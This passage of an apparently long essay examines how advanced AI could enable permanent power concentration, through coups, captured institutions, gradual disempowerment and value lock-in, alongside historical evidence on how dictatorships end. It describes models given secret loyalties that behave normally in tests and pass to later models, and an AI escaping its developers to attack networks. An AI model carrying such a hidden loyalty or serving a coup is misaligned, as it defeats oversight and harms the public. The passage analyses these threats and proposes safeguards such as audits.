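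Sabotage would be easiest while the leader's AI depended on a few large data centres, and much harder once the leader had factories and robots in thousands of places. In the example above, the best time to act would be the first twenty years, when the leader's share has barely changed. But the danger would be hard to see then, as it was for Qin's rivals.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* proposes putting data centres in several democracies and sharing the best AI widely wherever this is safe. Both would make it harder for one country to monopolise accelerating growth. But more capable systems could do more damage if misused, so the systems that would matter most for the balance of power are also the hardest to share safely.

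A single company would have a harder time outgrowing the world. Even with a monopoly on the best AI, it would need machines and buildings, and the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. In Forethought's example, a company buys $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before it loses its monopoly. Its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in that time. Forethought estimates that capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, so nine doublings would take nine years. In an added note, it says faster doubling is more plausible if AI has already improved itself far beyond AGI. The company's government would also have strong reasons to intervene long before the company outgrew the world.

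### Seizing a leading state from within

A small group could take over a country that is already powerful rather than build up a weaker one. So far this has required many other people to cooperate. Soldiers have had to obey the plotters or at least stay in their barracks, and officials have had to keep the government running afterwards. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament building.

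*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need for human cooperation. If AI systems could fight, gather intelligence and run government offices, a leader who controlled them would not have to persuade thousands of people to take part in something illegal. Suppose each person a coup needs has a 5% chance of refusing or giving the plot away, and they all decide independently. The chance that everyone goes along is about 0.6% if the coup needs a hundred people and 77% if it needs five. Real soldiers watch what others do and often join the side they expect to win, so their decisions are not independent, but a smaller plot is still easier to organise and to keep secret.

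The plotters would first need control of enough AI systems, and 80,000 Hours describes several ways they might get it. A head of state could order the armed forces to build systems that obey him personally, regardless of the law. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served that person when it mattered. If the company used this model to help build later ones, the loyalty might pass to them and eventually reach the army. A government or company with a great advantage in hacking could also disable or take over military systems built by others.

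A coup that relied on military AI would not require a fully automated army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a government when the plotters persuaded everyone else not to intervene. But armies test their weapons and have good reason to be careful with autonomous ones. Plotters would also have to trust the AI, because they would have few loyal humans to stop it if it turned on them.

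Mature democracies have almost never had coups, which suggests that the risk is low today. The record is weaker evidence about a future in which coups no longer need many people, because that need may be one reason coups have been so rare. Wealth, respect for the law and professional armies may also be reasons, and adding robots to the army would not by itself remove most of these.

The weakest step in this route comes after the coup, because controlling the American or Chinese government is not the same as controlling the world. 80,000 Hours accepts that the path to world control might still be long. The new rulers would still face nuclear-armed states, and a coup would probably frighten their allies into looking for other protection. However, a coup could solve the main problem with outgrowing the world. A group with obedient AI throughout the government and economy could stop companies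 from selling technology abroad and ignore complaints about the cost, which an elected American government would struggle to do.

Most proposed safeguards try to restore the check that human soldiers and officials used to provide by refusing orders. Developers could train AI systems to follow the law even when a superior orders them to break it. Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties in these systems, and better security inside companies would make it harder for one employee to insert them. Armies could require several people from different institutions to approve any major use of force. Legislatures and courts could have AI as good as the executive's, so that they could check what the executive was doing.

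A president or chief executive with enough authority could remove many of these protections when they became inconvenient, so the protections will work best if removing them takes time and attracts attention. Protecting against one group could also strengthen another. Close government supervision of AI companies, for example, would make a coup by a company less likely but could give officials the means to stage their own.

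### Capturing an international body

No international body today is powerful enough to be worth capturing as a means of ruling the world. The United Nations has no army of its own, and any of five countries can veto the Security Council's decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites but cannot punish a state that cheats. The atomic authority that Baruch proposed in 1946 would have had much more power, but governments never created it.

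If states created an international body to control AI or another dangerous technology, somebody could try to turn it to their own purposes. They would have to gain control of its staff, budget or votes and then use its enforcement powers against governments that objected. This would work only if member states could no longer resist or leave by then.

Something like this happened in ancient Greece. In 478 BCE, Athens and many smaller cities formed an alliance against Persia, now known as the Delian League. Members could contribute ships or money. Most came to prefer paying, and Athens used their money to build up its own navy, which later kept them in the alliance. When the island of Naxos tried to leave in about 470, the league's forces besieged it and made it stay. In 454, Athens moved the common treasury from the island of Delos to its own city.

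Voting rules that make a body harder to capture also make it easier for a minority to block enforcement. In a body with 15 members that needs q votes to act, a faction needs q votes to take control and 16 − q votes to protect a violator from punishment. Under a simple majority, both numbers are eight. If the body needs 12 votes to act, it is much harder to capture, but any four members can block enforcement. A body that is very hard to capture may therefore be too weak to do its job.

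A faction might control a governing body without a majority of the votes if it controlled the information that the other members relied on. In a fictional example from 80,000 Hours, a national council oversees all American AI development, and a company called Apex holds only three of its nine seats. But Apex supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, which subtly favour its interests, and the other members freely vote for what the company wants. An international body that bought all its AI from one supplier would be open to similar influence.

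Creating the body is the hardest step. Governments would probably be as suspicious of a new authority as the Soviet Union was of Baruch's. To make capture less dangerous, the founders could separate inspection from enforcement, leave armed forces under national command, use AI from several suppliers, and make emergency powers expire unless members renewed them. Members could also keep enough technology of their own to resist the body if it went wrong. That would have helped Naxos, but it would also help a state wanting to break the rules.

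### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also simply because states and economies need them. Even selfish leaders have some reason to keep citizens healthy and educated if the government depends on their taxes and labour. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue instead, that reason would disappear.

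The process could start with ordinary business decisions. A company replaces some of its workers with AI because its competitors have done so, and then lets AI make more of its decisions because people are too slow. Families and employers invest less in training people for jobs they expect to vanish, which makes AI even more attractive. As companies earn more from AI, they can spend more on shifting laws and public opinion in favour of AI.

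Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Suppose an economy of 100 units grows to 1,000 while the workers' share falls from 60% to 10%. Their pay rises from 60 to 100 units, but they have much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the economy grew only to 400, workers with the same 10% share would get 40 units and be a third poorer. In the worst cases, which they call absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems had more profitable uses for them.

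Oil-rich countries partly test the claim about governments. Several Persian Gulf monarchies live largely on oil revenue and give their citizens generous services but few political rights. Norway, however, was already a secure democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. But Norway still needs its people to work, and no country has yet had to preserve democracy without that need.

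Jedlička criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, and that technologies have never simply imposed themselves on societies. This is a good objection to claims that the decline is close to inevitable. *Gradual Disempowerment* expects companies to use their growing wealth to overcome opposition, but doesn't show that they would succeed. Jedlička also expects disruption before advanced AI arrives, because people will act on what they believe is coming. Conflict might lead to laws that protect workers, but it could also give a frightened government an excuse for emergency powers, which would bring back the danger of a coup.

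The weakest step is from dependence on AI to permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI disempowers humanity permanently only if people also lose every realistic way of taking those decisions back. A city that lets AI run its water supply can reverse that choice if it still has engineers who understand the pumps, another supplier, and a council with the authority to switch. Keeping these in place is a practical safeguard, though it costs money every year and may look wasteful while the AI works well. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people have lost, and say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

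Even complete disempowerment would not necessarily put one power in charge. Control might be split among many competing companies and AI systems, which would be closer to the leaderless stagnation that Bostrom allowed for than to a world government. Disempowerment could lead to rule by one power if a single company or government controls most of the AI, or if somebody later seizes control from a population that can no longer resist.

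### What governments and companies agreed in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check this monitoring, and an independent committee of each company's board would review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the rest of the industry.

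The companies met administration officials again on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December. They set 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum internal standards and the target date for their board committees to meet.

Auditors who check whether a model breaks into computer systems might come across a secret loyalty, but they would be more likely to find one if they looked for it. The published list of dangers does not mention loyalty to a person. The board committees may be able to stop a rogue employee, but they would have more trouble with a founder who controlled the board or a president who wanted the company's help.

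The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that a new dialogue would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while still competing for supremacy in AI.

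As Bessent described it, the dialogue would not limit how far ahead either country could get or let one inspect the other's projects, so it does little to prevent a widening lead. The incident channel could still help if either government was considering sabotage. An AI system that escaped its developers and attacked foreign networks might look like the start of a bid for domination, and a quick warning could persuade the other side that it was an accident.

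## What has ended dictatorships and empires so far?

Dictatorships and empires have lost power to foreign armies, rebellious subjects and disloyal officers. Others changed after a ruler died, or when the people running them stopped believing in the system. These causes often work together. In 1989 Poland's communists lost a partly free election to Solidarity, a movement they had once banned. They let the result stand partly because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was not going to send troops to keep them in power.

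A leader can fall while the regime survives, and when a regime falls, another dictatorship may replace it. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine who can lead and whose interests the leader must respect. Iran, for example, had one regime under its last two shahs and another under the clerics who overthrew the monarchy in 1979, with no democracy in between. About 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore led to democracy.

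### Foreign defeat

Nazi Germany is the clearest case of a totalitarian regime that fell to foreign armies. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan argues that nothing else would have removed the Nazis soon. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a more cautious foreign policy. Caplan thinks Hitler would probably have ruled for life if he had followed their advice.

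This may understate the danger from inside. In November 1939 a carpenter's bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes after Hitler had left, and in July 1944 army officers wounded him with another. But Germany was losing the war by then, so we can infer little from the officers' attempt about how they would have behaved in peacetime.

Foreign armies have removed few dictators since the Second World War. In 1979 Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge and Tanzania drove out Idi Amin of Uganda. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik, 2009) covers 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the war, and foreign intervention removed only 16 of them.

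That count leaves out regimes that fell because a foreign protector stopped helping them. Soviet troops had crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and reforms in Czechoslovakia in 1968. When Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that they would not do so again, most of Eastern Europe's communist governments fell within months.

### Coups and revolts

Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303 dictators in Svolik's count, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and assassins killed 20.

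Coups remove a smaller share of dictators who have ruled for a long time. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 leaders of 123 autocratic regimes, excluding monarchies, between 1992 and 2019. Among leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, coups removed 10%, revolts removed 24%, and 31% died in office. These figures are not directly comparable with Svolik's, which exclude natural deaths and include the Cold War, when coups were more common. But Svolik also found that insiders become less likely to remove a dictator the longer he rules. A long-ruling dictator has usually got rid of his strongest rivals, and the people around him have learned what happens to plotters. In the Soviet Union, colleagues forced out Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Nikita Khrushchev after nine, while Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev ruled much longer and died in office.

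According to Caplan's course notes, *Lecture 7*, the economist Gordon Tullock thought that truly popular revolutions were virtually impossible. Each person who joins one risks prison or death but hardly changes its chance of success, so everyone has a reason to stay at home. Tullock regarded supposedly popular revolutions as fights between rival elites, who attracted followers with better rations or promises of jobs. Caplan also gives a weaker version of this view, in which true believers start the movement and later recruits need rewards.

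The weaker version is more plausible, but it also leaves out safety in numbers. Few people dare to join a protest of fifty, but joining one of fifty thousand is much less dangerous. Tullock was right that elites matter, though. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked at how individual long-serving dictators had lost office and found that senior supporters had defected beforehand. In Burkina Faso, several of Blaise Compaoré's loyalists left him in 2010, and one of them founded what became the largest opposition party. Soldiers mutinied the next year, and mass protests forced Compaoré to resign in 2014. Dictators who died in office had kept their elites united behind the use of force. Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan had his security forces fire on protesters in Andijan in 2005, and he ruled until his death in 2016.

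Some kinds of dictatorship fall more often than others. Geddes and colleagues found that about 13% of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. Individual leaders lost power more often than their regimes did, at 16% to 20% a year in military regimes and about 5% in monarchies. Officers can return to the barracks and keep their careers, whereas a royal family that loses the throne usually loses everything. Personalist dictators, who control appointments and policy themselves rather than answering to a party or an army, also have strong reasons to hold on to power. After losing it, 69% of them went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37% of leaders from dominant-party regimes.

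The most durable modern dictatorships often began in revolutions. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way studied about twenty autocracies that came out of violent social revolutions after 1900, including those in Russia, China, Cuba and Iran. Around seven in ten lasted at least thirty years, compared with about one in five other autocracies. Levitsky and Way argue that these regimes' radical policies provoked civil wars and foreign attacks, and that the regimes that won were left with a disciplined party, a loyal army and few independent organisations to oppose them.

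Provoking enemies was a dangerous way for a regime to become strong. The Khmer Rouge's attacks on Vietnam, for example, led to its defeat. The strength gained this way also depended partly on people who had fought together, and a regime eventually has to hand power to people who did not.

### Caplan's account of the Soviet Union and China

Caplan thinks succession ended totalitarianism in the Soviet Union and China. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while their policies were starving millions. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that the new leaders changed the systems because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them, not because the systems had become unworkable.

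After Stalin died in 1953, several leading communists competed to replace him, and Khrushchev won. He kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. He also let many of Stalin's victims back into the Communist Party and allowed Alexander Solzhenitsyn to publish some of his writing about the camps. This demoralised loyal communists at home and abroad, because their own party was now calling Stalin a tyrant.

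The colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 stopped the public discussion of Stalin's crimes, but they did not bring back mass murder or large-scale slave labour. As they grew old, it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead the country. In 1985 they chose Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms set off changes he could not control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

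Change came faster in China. Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping took over after a short struggle. Deng made Mao's ideology much less important in daily life, in practice let farmers work for themselves, and gradually introduced markets. China was still a dictatorship, but Caplan considers it authoritarian rather than totalitarian from then on.

Caplan thinks both parties could have avoided this if holding on to power had been their first priority. The Soviet leadership could have considered only hardliners in 1985, and Mao could have killed every senior official he suspected of sympathizing with capitalism, including Deng.

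### The dilemma of contact with the outside world

According to Caplan, new leaders moderated these regimes mainly because freer countries existed alongside them. People in those countries were obviously richer and happier. Totalitarian governments tried to hide this from their subjects, but news got through, and senior officials were especially likely to see the difference for themselves. Many of these officials lost faith in their own system.

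A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, to protect its future leaders from foreign ideas that may weaken their faith. But totalitarian economies already struggle to innovate, and a closed one cannot borrow ideas from abroad. The regime would fall further behind its neighbours until they could remove it at little risk to themselves. Ordinary authoritarian governments have less need to isolate themselves, because many of them provide a reasonable standard of living and their officials find foreign countries less demoralising.

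The dilemma would disappear under a totalitarian world government, which would have no rivals to keep up with and no freer country for its officials to envy. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, because each state would only need to keep up with other stagnant ones. But the more states there were, the greater the chance that one would liberalise and make the others look bad.

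Caplan admits that he has few cases, and that the collapses across the Soviet bloc were so connected that they count as roughly one. He may also dismiss economic failure too quickly. Soviet growth had been slowing for years before 1985, and Gorbachev appealed to his colleagues partly because he seemed able to do something about it. Stagnation gave the party a reason to choose a reformer, even though it did not cause a revolt. This fits the other half of Caplan's dilemma, since slow growth was most alarming to a government that had to compete with the United States.

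Contact with the outside world does not always weaken a future ruler's determination. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, and Bashar al-Assad trained as an eye doctor in London before inheriting power in Syria. Both governed as harshly as their fathers. They may not have believed much of the official doctrine, but they had families and fortunes to protect. Deng, the reformer in Caplan's account, sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989. Leaders who lose faith in an ideology become more willing to change policies, but not necessarily to give up power.

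North Korea also shows how long a closed regime can last after falling behind. South Korea is much richer, but an attack on the North would risk a terrible war. China has helped support the regime, which has had nuclear weapons since 2006. Caplan's prediction that neighbours would eventually overwhelm a closed country depends on whether they are willing to try.

Some rulers have dismantled a dictatorship they could have kept. Francisco Franco supervised the education of Juan Carlos, whom he named as his successor in 1969. After Franco died in 1975, the new king helped Spain become a democracy. Many European monarchs of the nineteenth century also accepted a mostly ceremonial role. According to Caplan's course notes, Tullock's explanation was that people who inherit power haven't had to want it as badly as people who fight for it. Hereditary succession can therefore prevent a struggle over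 who rules next, but the heir may care less about keeping power.

Dictators also have personal reasons not to arrange a good succession, even if that would be safest for the regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that an heir can build up support and take over early. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan gave up the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept much of his power as head of the Security Council. In January 2022 the successor used a wave of protests to force him out of that post. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe lost power after his apparent attempt to install his wife as successor turned the army against him.

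### What happens when a dictator dies?

Dictatorships usually survive for at least a year after a leader dies in office, which is evidence against succession being their main weakness. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases. The figure was 43% after all other kinds of exit, but those include coups and civil wars that were often meant to end the regime.

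Even among personalist regimes, about 80% survive the leader's death, according to an interview in Meduza (2023). The people around the dictator usually want to keep their positions, which gives them a strong reason to agree quickly on a successor who will protect them. Good Authority notes that when Karimov died in Uzbekistan, the elite ignored the constitutional rule that the chairman of the Senate should take over, and the transition was still uneventful. Guinea is an exception. Soldiers seized power within days of Sékou Touré's death in 1984, and other soldiers did the same when the coup's leader died in office in 2008.

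Democracy is also unlikely to follow a long dictatorship. The table shows what Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found for leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years.

| Leaders in power for 20 years or more, 1992–2019 | Share who died in office | Share followed by democracy within a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 31% | 24% |
| Personalist | 40% | 20% |
| Personalist and at least 65 years old | 50% | 8% |

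When leaders left sooner, democracy followed in 48% of cases. Long-serving dictators tend to weaken parties, courts and civil society, which leaves little for a democracy to build on when they go.

Sudden deaths seem to have larger effects. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compares successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, because whether a bullet kills its target is partly luck. Successful assassinations of autocrats led to lasting moves towards democracy. An elite can prepare for the death of a sick old ruler, but an assassination may come before it has agreed on a successor. An autocrat who survives an attempt may also become more repressive, which would widen the difference in outcomes between successful and failed attempts.

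These results are strong evidence against the view that dictatorships collapse when their leaders die. They count less against Caplan, who was mainly explaining why totalitarian regimes became milder. Communist parties still ruled the Soviet Union a year after Stalin's death and China a year after Mao's, so both successions count as stable. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a dictator leaves, especially if he was a personalist ruler who had been in power for twenty years or more. Caplan would predict this, but they point out that repression usually rises near the end of such a reign, so part of the easing may be a return to normal.

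Caplan also believes that Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they had never aged. He puts the chance at 80% for Stalin, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018), who interviewed the researcher Anders Sandberg for *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Sandberg disagreed. He had used records of political leaders to build an informal statistical model of how age affects their chance of losing power. The risk was high for new dictators, fell as they eliminated their rivals, and later rose slowly, partly because of ageing. Removing the effect of ageing added only four years to the average dictator's rule of about twelve. He said that most dictators lose power to the dangerous people around them before old age matters.

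An average can hide a large effect on a few rulers. Suppose 80 out of 100 dictators last five years before their colleagues remove them, and the other 20 last forty years and die in office. The average reign is twelve years. If ending ageing does nothing for the first group but gives each member of the second another twenty years, the average rises by only four years, although the most secure dictators now rule for sixty. These numbers are invented, but the records show that natural death matters most for rulers who have already lasted a long time, and those are the rulers who matter for permanent rule. Sandberg's estimate is good evidence that most dictators would still fall fairly soon if ageing ended, but much weaker evidence about somebody as secure as Stalin.

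### How long do regimes and empires last?

Most modern dictatorships have been short-lived. In data from Geddes and colleagues, leaders lost power after about seven years on average, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Empires have lasted much longer, partly because historians count an empire as the same one even when its rulers change violently. Rome had more than twenty emperors in the fifty years after 235 CE, and many of them were killed by their own troops. A political scientist might divide that period into several regimes.

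*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Samuel Arbesman, 2011) examined 41 ancient empires, which lasted about 220 years on average. Old empires seemed no more likely to collapse than young ones, which suggests that empires do not wear out with age.

In *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied hundreds of premodern states and found instead that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, inequality, growing complexity or elites who took too much from everyone else might explain the rise. The larger sample makes their result more convincing, since 41 cases could easily fail to reveal a pattern. But both studies depend on debatable dates. For example, the Roman Empire ended in either 476 or 1453, depending on whether the Byzantine Empire counts as part of it.

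Neither study found that states became safer as they got older. Individual dictators, by contrast, face a lower risk of a coup as they remove their rivals. A ruler may defeat every plot against him while his state slowly weakens.

### Tokugawa Japan

Tokugawa Japan is a good case for studying how a closed order survives and ends, although it was not totalitarian. One family of military rulers, the shoguns, held power from 1603 to 1868, somewhat longer than the average empire on Arbesman's list lasted.

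The Tokugawa dealt with several of the dangers described above. To control the regional lords, the shogunate made them spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and leave their families there permanently as hostages. The travel and the second household also used up money that the lords might have spent on war. Branches of the Tokugawa family supplied an heir when the main line had none. In the 1630s the shogunate forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, suppressed Christianity and expelled the Portuguese. It allowed some trade with China, Korea and the Dutch, whom it confined to a small island at Nagasaki. After it crushed a large revolt in 1638, it faced no major war for two centuries.

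Meanwhile, Europe and the United States industrialised. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships that the shogunate could not stop. The shogunate signed treaties that many Japanese found humiliating. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought Western weapons, joined forces and overthrew the shogunate.

This is close to what Caplan predicts for a closed country, although it took more than two hundred years. Foreigners showed that the shogunate was weak, but Japanese rivals with their own armies and tax revenue brought it down. A world government would face no foreign fleets, but it could still face domestic rivals like Satsuma if it let local rulers keep their own troops.

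### Is surveillance already making dictatorships last longer?

Governments now have surveillance tools that earlier dictators lacked. There is fairly good evidence that these tools reduce protest, but much less that they keep regimes in power.

Some of the best evidence that AI can help a dictatorship suppress unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition AI. Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest, and their purchases reduced later unrest. To check that the technology was responsible, the researchers used the fact that protests are more common in good weather. Good weather led to fewer additional protests in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts also developed more new products, for private customers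 as well as the police, so government spending on surveillance may help fund better surveillance tools.

Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who don't protest. Xu Xu (2021) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who cannot tell which citizens are dangerous has to keep everybody fairly content. If surveillance identifies the real opponents, the dictator can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received digital surveillance systems, and found that local governments afterwards spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. These cuts may offset some of the security the regime gains from the arrests, since people who receive less from the state have more reason to resent it.

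Both studies compare places within one country whose regime has not fallen. They can measure protests, arrests and spending, but they cannot show whether the Communist Party will rule longer because of surveillance.

In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright compared 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017, of which 37 collapsed. The survivors had used more digital repression, on average, than those that fell. Dictatorships that used more of it also faced a lower risk of protest. The typical length of a dictatorship rose from about ten years between 1946 and 2000 to nearly twenty-five years after 2000.

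Advanced surveillance may help dictatorships last longer, but regimes that can afford it also tend to have money, capable officials and a strong party, which would help them survive anyway. Facial recognition spread too late to explain much of the increase in their lifespans since 2000. That increase may also be partly because coups have become less common since the Cold War and many of the weakest dictatorships fell around its end.

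Caplan doubted that better surveillance would prolong totalitarian rule by much. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so it had little need to find more. The main danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. East Germany supports his view. By 1989 its security service, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million, and it knew a great deal about the opposition. But when some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig that October, the authorities did not order the police to shoot, and the regime collapsed within weeks.

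Minxin Pei (2024) argues in *The Sentinel State* that surveillance in China, too, depends heavily on party organisation and large networks of informers, many of which existed before the new technology. In November 2022 people in several closely watched Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions. The police later used phone and camera data to find some of them. The government soon abandoned the restrictions, but the protests never seriously threatened its rule. In Bangladesh in 2024, Sheikh Hasina's government shut down the internet during mass protests, but she had to flee the country when the army would not keep her in power.

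The newest work mostly describes how China uses these tools and does not measure their effect on the regime's survival. *The Party's AI* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025) describes AI spreading through online censorship, policing, courts and prisons. AI could make each arrest cheaper and faster without making the regime last longer, if difficulty arresting people was never what threatened it.

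The figures on how dictators leave office put a rough limit on what stopping protest could achieve. Revolts removed 24% of the long-serving leaders in *After Putin*. If surveillance had prevented all of those revolts, about three-quarters of the exits would still have happened, and some of the leaders it saved would later have died or lost power in another way. Surveillance would make a bigger difference if it also prevented coups, which have removed far more dictators overall. A ruler who could read his generals' messages would be harder to surprise, but the security chief running the system would know everyone's secrets, including the ruler's, and would be well placed to organise a coup himself.

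## Could technology remove the causes that ended them?

Past regimes ended because rulers died, officers disobeyed, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could eventually remove all of these causes. If they are right, the history of dictatorships and empires is a poor guide to how long a future regime could last.

### The argument in outline

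Riedel (2021) had already made a case of this kind in *Value lock-in notes*. The later version has four steps:

1. An institution can store a detailed record of its values for millions of years without losing any of it.
2. It can build AI systems that reliably act on those values.
3. It can catch and correct any drift in those systems by checking them against preserved originals.
4. If it already dominates the world, it can stop anyone else from disrupting it.

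An institution that managed all this could keep pursuing the same values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The values could be almost anything, including reverence for one religion, a ban on certain weapons, or a rule that all major decisions must be democratic.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AGI exists, but not superintelligence, and they accept that the necessary techniques might take time to develop afterward. The last step of their argument also assumes that the institution has uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. So their argument is about how an institution could keep control of the world, and leaves open how it would gain that control.

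They claim only that such an institution is feasible. They allow that almost nobody might want to build one whose goals even its founders could never change, and that most people might reach similar moral views after enough thought, in which case it would matter less who built it.

They are confident that values could be stored and disruption suppressed, but less sure that engineers could give AI systems the intended values and that the systems would keep them. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot show that they have found every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

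### Storing values without errors

Writing preserves some of what people valued, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. An institution with AGI could preserve much more. It could train an AI system to understand its values, have the founders discuss a huge range of difficult cases with it, and save the system as a file. If scientists learned to emulate human brains on computers, the institution could save the founders' minds too.

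A computer file is a long string of bits, each either 0 or 1, and faults sometimes flip a bit. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of being wrong about a particular bit, and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Exactly two of the three copies can be wrong in three ways, and all three can be wrong in one way. With five copies, an error requires at least three to be wrong, which has a chance of about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies makes an error roughly thirty times less likely.

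Over long periods the copies also need repair. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage every year, and once a year the institution corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, it should expect most of them to be damaged in the same year about 300 times in a million years. With eleven, the chance of this happening even once in that time is about 0.04%. But if nobody repaired the copies, after 69 years each would have an even chance of being damaged, and so there would be an even chance that most of them were.

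A stored mind would contain an enormous number of bits, so plain copying would be wasteful. Engineers already have better error-correcting codes, which can make the chance of error in a long message arbitrarily small while adding only a fixed proportion of extra storage. Computers can also check their work as they go. For a calculation with w steps, the hardware needed to do this reliably grows in proportion to w × log(w), so a trillion-step calculation would need only about twice as much checking per step as a million-step one.

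All of these methods rely on errors being independent. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that something corrupts every copy at once, such as a bug in the program that writes them all.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong, independent errors only | With a 0.1% chance of a shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 0.1% |

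The risk never falls below 0.1%, however many copies the institution makes. Spreading the copies around the world protects them from a fire or an earthquake, but not from a bug they all contain.

### Can AI systems outvote their own mistakes?

*AGI and Lock-in* also proposes majority votes among AI systems to remove random changes in their values. Independent errors are much harder to get here than with damaged disks, because identical AI systems that receive identical information may all make the same mistake. The paper therefore suggests giving the systems slightly different backgrounds before they vote.

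A vote among an AI model's answers can often find the right one if the model's errors are random, but not if it gives the same wrong answer every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error by asking models the same questions at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. This is mildly encouraging for the voting proposal, although a vote comes too late if one system has already done something irreversible.

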